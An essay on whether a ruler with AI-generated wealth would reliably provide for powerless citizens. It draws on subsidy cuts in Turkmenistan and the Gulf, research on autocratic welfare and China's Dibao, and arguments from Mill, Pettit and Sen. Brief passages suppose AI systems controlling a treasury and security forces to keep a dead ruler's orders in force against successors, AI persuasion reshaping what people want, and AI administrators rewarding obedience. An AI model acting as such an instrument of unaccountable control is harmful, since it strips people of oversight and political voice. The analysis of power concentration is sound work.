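Turkmenistan's experience suggests that a written guarantee offers little protection when the ruler controls the body that wrote it. President Saparmurat Niyazov gave residents free gas, electricity and water from 1993. *Turkmenistan Eliminates Generous Energy and Utilities Subsidies for Citizens* (Kim, 2015) reports that he first promised them for ten years and then extended the promise to 2030. The country's People's Council endorsed the policy in 1992 and again in 2003, when the policy included free table salt.

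In September 2018 his successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, who also chaired the Council, signed a resolution that ended the benefit 11 years early by making people pay for all four from January 2019. The Government of Turkmenistan's *Starting from January 1, 2019, the population of the country is provided* gives the text, which describes the 1992 and 2003 decisions as "outdated".

Berdimuhamedov had been shrinking the subsidies for years. After taking office in 2007, he capped free electricity at 35 kilowatt-hours per person per month, roughly what a refrigerator uses. He lowered the cap to 25 in 2013 and ended free petrol rations in 2014. Kim expected the government to abolish the subsidies because gas prices had fallen and Russia was buying less. By some estimates, the subsidies cost more than 22 percent of national output.

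Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the earlier cuts, since world energy prices were high for most of the years from 2010 to late 2014. In 2018, Berdimuhamedov justified the decision without admitting to a shortage. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that he said incomes had "significantly increased", while people were queuing for bread and riots had broken out over food.

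### What Gulf governments cut

Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced more than $100 billion of new spending, roughly $5,000 per citizen, in February and March 2011, while uprisings spread across the Arab world. By the time oil prices collapsed in late 2014, the uprisings no longer seemed likely to reach Riyadh. In September 2016 the government suspended many bonuses and allowances for public employees. It restored them in April 2017, after activists called online for protests.

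Other cutbacks lasted even after oil revenue recovered. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 percent in July 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand for oil. High oil prices gave the government a budget surplus in 2022. It set aside 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion) that summer, much of it for poorer citizens, but left the tax at 15 percent.

Jim Krane, an energy researcher at Rice University, found that at least nine Middle Eastern governments had partly withdrawn energy subsidies since 2014, raising some prices that had not changed for more than 50 years (summarised in Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds*). Scholars had described cheap energy as a right of citizenship that rulers could not take back. Krane thinks "customary privileges" is a better description, because rulers can restrict such benefits or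 replace them with others.

In 2026 Gulf governments have been cutting some benefits and adding others during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Saudi Arabia will raise household electricity prices by 5 to 17 percent in January 2027, and most water bills will double or triple, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Saudiarabien höjer elpriserna rejält*. To compensate, the government will pay state employees, soldiers, pensioners and households on welfare an extra 500 riyals ($133) a month. It will also raise the minimum wage for Saudis in private companies from 4,000 riyals a month to 6,000 by mid-2028, at employers' expense.

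MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that, in the wider plan for 2027, spending on health and social development will fall by 16 percent and on education by 5 percent, while military spending will rise by 3 percent. Together, education, health, social development and municipal services will get about 8 percent less than in 2026. Part of this drop may be the end of emergency wartime spending, which pushed the 2026 budget 9 percent over plan. Falling income does not explain the cuts, since the government expects slightly more revenue in 2027 than in 2026, but the cost of servicing debt will rise by 31 percent.

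Elsewhere, governments have protected citizens from the war's effects. Đại Đoàn Kết's *Vùng Vịnh tăng trợ cấp chi phí sinh hoạt cho người dân* (2026) reports that Gulf governments are spending more on subsidies and social support as food and energy prices rise. Kuwait's 2026/27 budget keeps subsidies on basic goods, according to Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026).

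### Why the cuts met little resistance

Older theories predicted unrest when governments cut subsidies. IGC (2025), a research centre in London, still warns in a policy brief that people in the Middle East and North Africa see subsidies as an entitlement, so reforms can contribute to serious unrest. In Ecuador, which also exports oil, mass protests in 2019 forced the government to abandon a plan to end fuel subsidies. Yet Krane found that citizens in the Middle East's oil-exporting autocracies had mostly accepted their losses without demanding democracy.

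One reason is that rulers often replaced what they took. Krane argues that rulers have some control over which benefits they provide as long as the total stays roughly constant, and Gulf governments went on paying large public salaries. Saudi Arabia's monthly payments for 2027 follow the same approach. *Persian Gulf public amenable to energy subsidy reforms* (2016) reports Krane's survey of Gulf residents about giving up cheap electricity. Just over half did not oppose paying the full cost if they got another benefit in exchange. When he asked about higher prices, 32 percent signalled opposition. These answers probably overstate consent, because people in an autocracy may hesitate to tell an interviewer that they oppose government policy.

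Fear is another reason. Krane writes that governments changed their social policies under "a heightened level of repression", and it is hard to tell how many people were content and how many were afraid to complain. This difference matters a great deal for the security standard, because people are about as well off when a ruler swaps one benefit for another of equal value, but a ruler who can silence them doesn't need to offer the swap.

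Rulers who want to avoid discontent may also choose carefully what to cut. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, asked Qataris to choose between different kinds of subsidy and state spending. They concluded that benefits open to all citizens do more to uphold the bargain between ruler and citizens than favours to well-connected people. This gives universal benefits some protection as long as the ruler still cares what citizens think.

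### Whether rulers give less the longer they rule

Melnick and colleagues found that benefits declined under long-serving leaders, using data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Their main measure of public goods is a rating of how fairly governments provide services to people with different politics, which is roughly a measure of whether clinics and schools reach outsiders. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for coalition size, income, population, resource wealth and the leader's age and health.

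The table shows the size of the changes in standard deviations, using figures from a 2023 draft of the paper. Coalition size runs from 0 to 1. "Total benefits" is the sum of public goods, corruption opportunities for supporters and freedom of assembly.

| Outcome | Leader's tenth year compared with the first | Coalition size of 0.8 compared with 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits | −0.13 | about +1 |
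| Public goods | −0.05 | about +0.4 |
| Freedom of assembly | −0.17 | +1.1 |

The researchers assumed that the decline slows over time, so that the fall from year 10 to year 100 would be no larger than the fall in the first ten years. No leader in the data ruled for close to a century, so this is an extrapolation.

The evidence on freedom is firmer than the evidence on services. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader's other years, freedom of assembly still fell significantly and torture still rose. Public goods and total benefits also changed in the expected direction, but not significantly. Significant results are hard to get from this comparison because the average leader in the data lasts only about four years.

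Their model is more worrying for AI than these averages. In it, a ruler gives the public more than supporters require because a revolt would make losing office more likely. This incentive is proportional to the square of how much a revolt would lower the ruler's chance of staying in office. Suppose a revolt would lower that chance by 10 percentage points, from 95 to 85 percent. If automated forces cut the drop to 0.1 points, the incentive would be 10,000 times weaker. Ordinary rulers become safer as they learn which supporters to trust, but a ruler with automated forces might be that safe from the first year.

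### Why autocrats' pensions tend to last

Some autocrats make promises about the distant future that people believe. *The Autocratic Welfare State* (Knutsen and Rasmussen 2017) used data on 140 countries going back to the 1880s and found that autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, though their schemes covered fewer people. It also found that pensions made autocratic governments less likely to collapse.

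Knutsen and Rasmussen argue that these pensions are club goods for groups that the ruler depends on, and that they make the promise of future money credible. An army officer with 20 years of service and a pension due at 60 has a reason to defend the government, since a new one might not pay him. The ruler has a reason to keep the scheme going, because cancelling it would anger thousands of armed men at once. Unlike extra payments made at the ruler's discretion, a pension scheme also has rules and records, so everyone covered can see when the government breaks its word.

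This explains why a pension can outlast a cheap electricity tariff even though the same ruler could legally cancel either. The protection is much weaker for people the ruler does not depend on. He could set up a pension scheme for all 10 million residents of the imaginary country, with accounts, statements and a retirement age, but to be protected they would still need some way to hurt him if he closed it. If machines replaced the officers and officials, even their pensions would lose this protection.

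### How AI wealth would differ from oil wealth

Oil prices swing widely, and the oil eventually runs out. Revenue from AI could also fall, for instance if chips wore out or a competitor undercut the country's exports, but it would not depend on using up a fixed stock. The scale of the revenue matters more, because it could fall a long way and still cover the stipends. If the imaginary country's revenue fell from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, stipends of $20,000 would take 4 percent of it instead of 2. Even after a 90 percent fall, they would take 20 percent. In this respect AI wealth makes lasting generosity more likely, provided that rulers do not let other commitments grow with revenue. Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget shows how war can squeeze social spending while revenue rises, and a ruler in an arms race with other AI-rich countries might always feel short of money.

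AI could also make services cheaper. Giving 10 million people ten medical consultations a year costs $5 billion at $50 each. At 10 cents each it costs $10 million, and a ruler would save almost nothing by ending the service. In oil states, cheap energy made generosity more expensive, because people used more of the fuel that the government wanted to export. Turkmenistan was consuming about 37 percent of its own gas by 2015, according to Kim. AI services could have a milder version of this problem if the ruler had other uses for the computing power. The land and energy that people need might not get cheaper either. On balance, though, falling costs make generosity easier to sustain.

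Oil wealth depends on foreigners in a way that AI wealth might not, because oil is worth little unless ships can carry it to buyers. According to Euronews' *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies* (2026), the World Bank expects Gulf economies to shrink this year even though oil has become more expensive. Abraham reports in *Iran cuts subsidies as US blockade deepens economic crisis* that a US blockade has forced Iran to cut subsidies and ration essential goods. A country whose machines made most of what it needed would be less exposed to such shocks, although it might still need to import chips and minerals.

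The same independence would remove some outside pressure to treat people well. Qatar loosened its rules for migrant workers under foreign criticism, and the British helped replace the sultan of Oman who refused to build schools. A ruler who did not need foreign buyers, workers or protection could ignore such pressure. Independence would make the money steadier but the ruler harder to influence, and the second effect matters more for people the ruler has no wish to help.

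Oil rulers also have to prepare their countries for life after oil. Non-oil activity now makes up 57.7 percent of Saudi output, the highest share on record, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). This shift gives rulers a reason to educate workers, but also to cut subsidies, which discourage people from taking private jobs. Berdimuhamedov told Turkmens in 2018 that each person had to "adapt" to a market economy. A ruler whose machines did all the work could not use that excuse and would not need to push people into jobs, so stipends might be a little safer, although schools would be less safe.

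### If a ruler's instructions outlived the ruler

New rulers often change what the state gives people. Qaboos and Sheikh Zayed expanded welfare after replacing thrifty relatives, whereas Berdimuhamedov started rationing what Niyazov had given away. AI might keep a dead ruler's instructions in force if AI systems controlled the treasury and security forces and prevented a successor from changing those instructions.

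Binding later rulers to the first ruler's instructions could partly solve the commitment problem. Suppose five rulers follow one another, and each independently has a one in five chance of being someone who would pay nothing. The chance that all five pay is about 33 percent. If the first ruler's instructions bound the other four, the chance of uninterrupted payments would be 80 percent. But in the other 20 percent of cases, people would get nothing under any of the five, whereas with ordinary succession at least one would almost certainly pay.

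The instructions would also need careful wording. A fixed payment of $20,000 would lose half its value in about 24 years if prices rose by 3 percent a year. An order to support "all citizens" would not protect people whose citizenship the ruler had already revoked. The ruler could still rewrite the instructions while he was alive, unless he gave up the ability to do so. A generous ruler might hesitate to give it up, because that would give the machines power over him.

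In the model that Melnick and colleagues use, a ruler who is more likely to live to the next period can give the coalition fewer rewards, because its members expect to keep their places for longer. The ruler then provides less of both public and private goods. A regime that everyone expected to outlast its founder might therefore provide less from the start, unless the founder chose to be generous with the surplus.

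### Running short of money and changing one's mind

Rulers cut benefits because they cannot easily afford them or because they no longer want to pay. AI abundance would mainly address the first cause, but rulers can stop wanting to pay even when there is no shortage. Kuwait took benefits from people by revoking their citizenship, and the savings were too small to explain the decision. Saudi Arabia kept its higher tax during a surplus.

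Suppose that in an oil state there is a 4 percent chance each year that a shortage ends a benefit, and a 1 percent chance that the ruler ends it for some other reason. The benefit then has about a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If AI removed the risk of shortage and changed nothing else, that chance would rise to 74 percent. But surveillance and automated forces could also weaken the fear that makes rulers hesitate to end benefits. If that raised the risk of the ruler ending the benefit from 1 to 5 percent a year, its chance of lasting 30 years would fall back to 21 percent. These probabilities are invented, and we can't cleanly estimate either risk from oil states, because rulers' money and fear have usually risen and fallen together.

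A generous ruler could reduce the risk by giving people assets instead of a yearly stipend. At a 5 percent return, an income of $20,000 takes $400,000 of capital. Giving that to all 10 million residents would cost $4 trillion, or 40 percent of one year's revenue. A later ruler would then have to seize people's property instead of stopping a payment. That might not deter someone who controls the courts, but he would find it much harder to seize shares held in a country with independent judges.

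## Whether being well provided for without political power is tolerable

Suppose the ruler of the imaginary country keeps every promise, and each of the 10 million residents gets $20,000 a year, a good flat and excellent medical care for life. The residents have no part in governing and cannot remove the ruler. Philosophers debated what would still be wrong with such a country long before anyone thought AI could pay for it.

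### If welfare is all that counts

One view is that very little would be wrong with being well provided for without political power. On this view, political rights are valuable because they tend to make people's lives go better, so people who were already safe, healthy and comfortable could do without them. Most people also have no real vote to lose, as 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. Many of those six billion are also poor, and would be much better off under a generous ruler than under their current one.

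Voters in democracies would lose political power, but a single vote rarely decides an election, and they might keep most of their personal freedom. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that there is "no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule". A ruler could let people travel, worship and publish as they liked while deciding everything else himself.

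Invented scores show how strong this case can be. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, the average life today is worth 5 in a country without fair elections and 8 in a democracy, and a comfortable life under the generous ruler is worth 7. If such rulers governed the whole world, six billion people would gain two points each and the other 2.3 billion would lose one each. The average would rise from 5.8 to 7.

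The result changes if the comparison is with a democracy that also has AI abundance. If life there were worth 9, everyone under the generous ruler would be two points worse off than in that democracy. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, makes this comparison in an interview with the organization. She says that even an enlightened welfare state, where people live well on handouts, would be a lot less good than a future with proper representation and good ways of deliberating.

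The difference adds up if the regime lasts. Suppose it lasts 1,000 years, and people who refuse it have some chance of reaching the rich democracy after 50 years but otherwise stay at today's average. With these scores, refusing gives higher expected welfare if that chance is above about 39 percent, so even someone who cares only about welfare might turn the generous ruler down.

### Mill's good despot

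The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. For the sake of argument, he granted that the despot would make good laws, appoint good officials and keep taxes light. He pointed out that this would take an all-seeing ruler, able to supervise every district in a 24-hour day. AI might remove that obstacle, but Mill said his argument did not depend on the obstacle.

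He objected mainly to what such a government would do to the people living under it. Most people think hard about something only if their thinking might have some practical effect. Under an absolute ruler, an ordinary person's ideas about public affairs have no effect, so most people stop thinking about the subject. Their sympathies narrow too, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it. They turn to their material interests and, once the ruler has taken care of those, to amusement.

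Mill concluded that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. He thought the Romans might have rebelled against the cruel emperor Tiberius if two generations of mild rule under Augustus had not broken their spirit.

Mill expected the ordinary business of life to preserve some practical intelligence even under a despot. AI abundance could weaken that intelligence further, because people with stipends and machines would have less of that business to do.

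Mill also considered a despot who allowed a free press and elected councils. Sooner or later, most people would oppose something he wanted. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would have to suppress them or live in permanent conflict with them, and Mill was sure he would eventually lose. A ruler with automated police and soldiers might not lose. His people would have their liberties only "on sufferance", in Mill's phrase, since he could take them back at any moment.

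The evidence for Mill's claims about character is thin. He relied on sweeping historical generalizations and a contemptuous picture of "Oriental" peoples, and he had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed Indians without their consent. He also claimed that real education leads people to demand control over their own lives. South Korea and Taiwan fit this, but the Gulf monarchies have sent large numbers of citizens to university without giving up power.

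Another objection is that most citizens of democracies do little more than vote every few years, so they may already be nearly as passive as Mill feared. If so, his argument supports juries, unions and town councils more than it supports national elections. A despot could allow some of these, but he could shut them down if he disliked what they did.

### The kindly master

While Mill worried about how powerlessness affects people, the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit thinks it is wrong even if it doesn't affect them. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

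The standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a kind master who has the right to whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it. Republican philosophers say they are not free, because they can do as they wish only while the master allows it.

Pettit compares this view with two others. Suppose a resident of the imaginary country likes writing poems in praise of the ruler, who has banned critical ones. On the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view she is free, because nothing stops her from doing what she wants. On Berlin's view she is not, because freedom requires that even the options she doesn't want be open to her. If the ruler lifted the ban but could bring it back tomorrow, she would be free on Berlin's view but not on Pettit's, because what she could write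 would still depend on the ruler's permission.

In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit gives the example of the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists hated. The British Parliament repealed the act in the 1760s but declared that it had the right to tax the colonists in this way whenever it wished. The colonists objected to the declaration even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

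Pettit wants the law to guarantee social security, basic education and legal help, because people who are hungry, homeless or ill may have to depend on someone's charity, which gives that person power over them. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The $20,000 stipends would help residents do this with their neighbours and employers, but not with the ruler.

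He has another test for governments. When the state makes a decision that some people dislike, they should be able to put it down to bad luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent will. He thinks they can do so only if they share control over the people who decide, so no amount of money would satisfy this test.

If the ruler is certain never to interfere, the resident's life will go exactly as it would in a free country, so a sceptic could ask what harm the unused power does. Pettit answers that the resident's life goes that way because the ruler wants it to. That will convince people who think relationships of power matter in themselves, and evidence about the ruler's behaviour could not settle the disagreement.

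On Pettit's account, domination is weaker when interfering is harder or riskier. If a ruler set up the stipends so that nobody, including him, could ever stop them, residents would depend less on his will. But they could not improve the scheme, and Pettit wants people to be able to amend the rules they live under.

### Freedom as part of well-being

The economist Amartya Sen argued that well-being depends on people's freedom, meaning what they are able to do and be, as well as on how they end up living. He compared someone who is starving with someone who is fasting. Both are equally short of food, but the person fasting could eat and has chosen not to.

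If he is right, a resident who would have chosen the same flat, job and town anyway is still worse off for having had no alternative, so the score of 7 for life under the generous ruler may be too high. How much worse off the resident is depends on how many choices the ruler leaves open, and a tolerant ruler might leave open nearly everything except politics.

Sen also valued political freedom as a protection against famine. He observed that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because voters and newspapers punish governments that let people starve. People would not need that protection if provision never failed. He also thought that people need open public discussion to work out what they value. He left it to such discussion to settle exactly how much each freedom is worth, whereas in the imaginary country the ruler would decide this for everyone.

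Asking residents whether they were satisfied would not show whether life without political power was tolerable. Pettit recounts Berlin's objection that if freedom only meant getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. A ruler with persuasive AI might find it easier to change what people want than to give them what they want.

### Ambition and moral progress

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, fears that nobody could rise through talent or effort once AI does every job better than people, including starting companies. Stipends could not make up for that loss. His best case, quoted in Alexander's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is a society like a much richer and more unequal Norway, in which everyone lives well and nothing changes. Important people would owe their position to something that they or a relative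 did before advanced AI arrived, much as feudal families owed theirs to an ancestor's battles.

Alexander doubts that society would be so static. He imagines someone who invests half of a $50,000 basic income early in an AI boom, when money might grow a thousandfold in a year. She would have $25 million at the start of the second year, while friends who had spent everything would have only their $50,000. People might also move into virtual worlds where each could be the richest person around.

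These replies are about money. Under small-coalition rule, the saver with $25 million would have no more influence over the ruler than her friends have, and the ruler could take her savings.

Much of what Laine fears would also happen in a democracy with the same machines, since AI would write better novels than people there too. Rule by a few people would also close off politics, one of the careers in which being human might remain an advantage. A gifted speaker with no money can win a seat on a city council, but in the imaginary country she could only try to become a courtier.

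People will differ over how much lacking political power matters. Millions of people still enjoy chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Someone who is happy raising children, playing music and climbing mountains might miss very little, but a person who wants to change the world would lose the chance to do so, even with a large stipend.

Hadshar's profile also discusses whose values would shape the future. Even a benevolent ruler or an enlightened elite would represent fewer values and ways of life than a whole population does, and might never question the views they started with. She asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy.

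The British Parliament voted to abolish the slave trade in 1807, after two decades of campaigning that included mass petitions, and most of the people who signed them could not vote. So people without a vote can contribute to moral progress, but only if they can speak and organise and if someone in power has a reason to listen.

Autocrats have sometimes made moral reforms before democracies did. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861, while slavery was still legal in much of the United States. Hadshar accepts that a ruler who cared about getting things right could bring about more moral reflection than there would otherwise be, though that reflection would draw on a narrow range of experience.

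How long the ruler's values lasted would matter as much as how good they were. Suppose a ruler was right on nine moral questions out of ten, far more than most of his contemporaries. If AI systems kept enforcing his views after his death, his mistake on the tenth question would last indefinitely.

### When welfare is a means of control

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the ruler attaches no conditions to what he gives, but real governments often do. China's Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, or Dibao, pays cash to households with incomes below a set line. Jennifer Pan's *Buying Inertia* (2015) compares two poor families in the city of Qingdao. Mrs Wang and her husband sold mops and wash basins in the street. He had an injury, and she feared they could not make ends meet. Neighbourhood officials told her not to bother applying, because she could find another job or ask relatives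 for help.

Ten minutes' walk away, officials took the initiative and got Dibao for Mr Li, a healthy man in his forties who was not working. He had recently been released and was threatening to protest outside government offices about an injury he had suffered in prison. The officials heard about this from block captains, mostly older women who report on their neighbours, and said they wanted to "stabilize his mental state".

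Pan tested whether such cases were typical. In an online experiment, she sent county governments requests for help with Dibao, some of which included a threat of collective action. Counties were 30 percent more likely to reply to the requests with threats. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu 2016) reports an experiment on 2,103 counties, about a third of which responded without any threat. A 30 percent rise would take that response rate to roughly 43 percent. The experiment measured replies rather than payments, and Pan's evidence on who got money comes from elsewhere.

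She surveyed 100 neighbourhoods in four cities. Neighbourhoods with good networks of informants were three times as likely as the others to give Dibao to potential troublemakers, such as former prisoners, and less likely to give it to disabled people. She also collected records of extra payments in 36 cities between 2008 and mid-2013. Officials tended to make these payments shortly before important political meetings, when they expected protests. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment, because neighbourhoods that watch their residents closely may differ in other ways.

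Vortherms (2022), reviewing Pan's later book *Welfare for Autocrats*, explains that enrolling people in Dibao also helped officials gather information on them and made them dependent on the state. Pan calls this "repressive assistance". Her chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* found that this assistance may not have reduced protest on average among the people it targeted, but did deter particular acts when officials watched someone closely. Vortherms adds that the practice may cause more discontent among poor people whom officials pass over than it prevents.

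Urban Dibao has shrunk since Pan's fieldwork, according to *Central-local relations, accountability and defensive administration*, so her findings may not describe the programme now.

Other autocracies have used benefits in similar ways. *Coercive Distribution* (Albertus, Fenner and Slater 2018) uses global and Latin American statistics and historical case studies to argue that autocrats often distribute benefits on their own initiative to tighten their hold on power. Through land reform, for example, a ruler can weaken rich rivals by breaking up their estates, and if he gives farmers plots without secure titles, they depend on him from then on. The book calls distribution under such rulers one of coercion's "most effective expressions".

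It is less clear whether a ruler whom nobody threatened would want this control. Pan's findings suggest he might, since most of the protests Chinese officials tried to prevent were small and posed no danger to the regime. She reports that popular uprisings removed only 11 percent of the autocrats who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, while regime insiders removed 68 percent.

But Pan explains the officials' behaviour partly by the practical harm protests do. They interrupt production, scare off investors and take up officials' time, and one incident can ruin a local official's career. A ruler whose machines did the work would lose little from protests unless people damaged the machines. He might still dislike disorder or criticism, and AI administrators with orders to keep the peace might go on rewarding obedience long after anyone had a reason to want it.

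The design of the payments would also matter. Dibao was useful for control because officials had discretion over who qualified. An equal payment to everyone gives officials less to bargain with, as long as nobody can freeze an individual's account. But Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance lets autocrats replace benefits for everyone with repression aimed at particular people. A ruler could then drop the universal stipend and keep control for less money, so the payments would continue only through his goodwill.

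### Whether leaving could replace voting

People who cannot vote a ruler out might be able to leave for another, as in Alexander's story of "god-kings" competing for subjects. That would protect them only if there were several rulers, people were free to leave, and the rulers wanted more subjects.

There might be only one ruler. Hadshar's profile discusses the possibility of a single global power with no rivals. It also considers whether whoever led in AI could claim resources in space first and hold them indefinitely, though it says this advantage may not exist. Or a few rulers might agree not to compete.

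Freedom to leave does little for people who have nowhere tolerable to go. Pettit told Persuasion that Thomas Jefferson did not want industry in North America because he thought factory workers would be at the mercy of employers, with no acceptable alternative. Even when there is a good alternative, moving can be a burden. If a rival ruler offers $20,000 a year and moving is as bad for a resident as losing $6,000 a year, her own ruler can cut her stipend to $14,000 before she would be better off leaving.

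Threatening to leave would also get her nothing unless the ruler minded losing her. If machines could earn $30,000 a year from her share of the land and energy, as in the earlier example, he would gain $50,000 a year from her departure, including the stipend he would no longer pay. He would have to value her company, her loyalty or the size of his population more than that.

Rulers who need people have a reason to lock them in. East Germany's government needed workers, and it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after about 3 million people had left. But a ruler who doesn't need people has little reason to compete for them. Being able to leave therefore protects people best between these extremes, for instance when rulers want subjects for prestige and would be ashamed to hold them by force.

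Rulers who wanted a large population might not want existing people. Alexander suggests that billionaires could fill their worlds with their own descendants or with genetically engineered people. He expects the billionaires to treat their descendants well, but after a few thousand years the poor people left on Earth would be a tiny fraction of humanity.

Where the conditions held, being able to leave would do some of what a vote does. Rulers who mistreated people could lose them, which on Pettit's account weakens domination. Several worlds with different rulers would also preserve more ways of life than one world would, which answers part of Hadshar's worry. But people would be choosing among rulers' decisions without helping to make any, and prisoners, small children and the very ill could not easily move. Alexander also mentions that people might pool their resources and make some other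 plan. A colony that governed itself would come closer to political freedom than any choice of god-kings, but it would need territory that the god-kings had not already taken.

### Where people disagree about values and where about facts

The table applies the three standards for "tolerable" to a ruler who provides generously and never stops.

| Standard | Does life there meet it? | What people would still dispute |
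|---|---|---|
| Material | Yes | Whether to compare it with life today or with a democracy that is just as rich (values) |
| Security | Yes, if security means that the payments keep coming | Whether depending on one person's will is bad when nothing goes wrong (values) |
| Freedom, personal | Possibly | Whether an unthreatened ruler would still want control (facts) |
| Freedom, political | No | How much the loss matters (values) and whether people could leave instead (facts) |

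Some arguments about values depend partly on facts. Mill claims that people under a kind ruler stop thinking and stop caring about one another. If he is right, someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to object to such rule, because those lives may not go well. If he is wrong, that person may have no objection left, though Pettit and Sen still would. Testing the claim would require following people for decades under a ruler who provided well, allowed personal freedom and faced no threat, and no country has had such a ruler.

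Many people may also want a say because they don't believe that any ruler would reliably keep providing for them. Someone who says she would never give up her vote for $20,000 a year may doubt that the money would keep coming, or she may care about the vote itself. Asking her about a payment that could never stop would help to separate these reasons, if she could believe in it.
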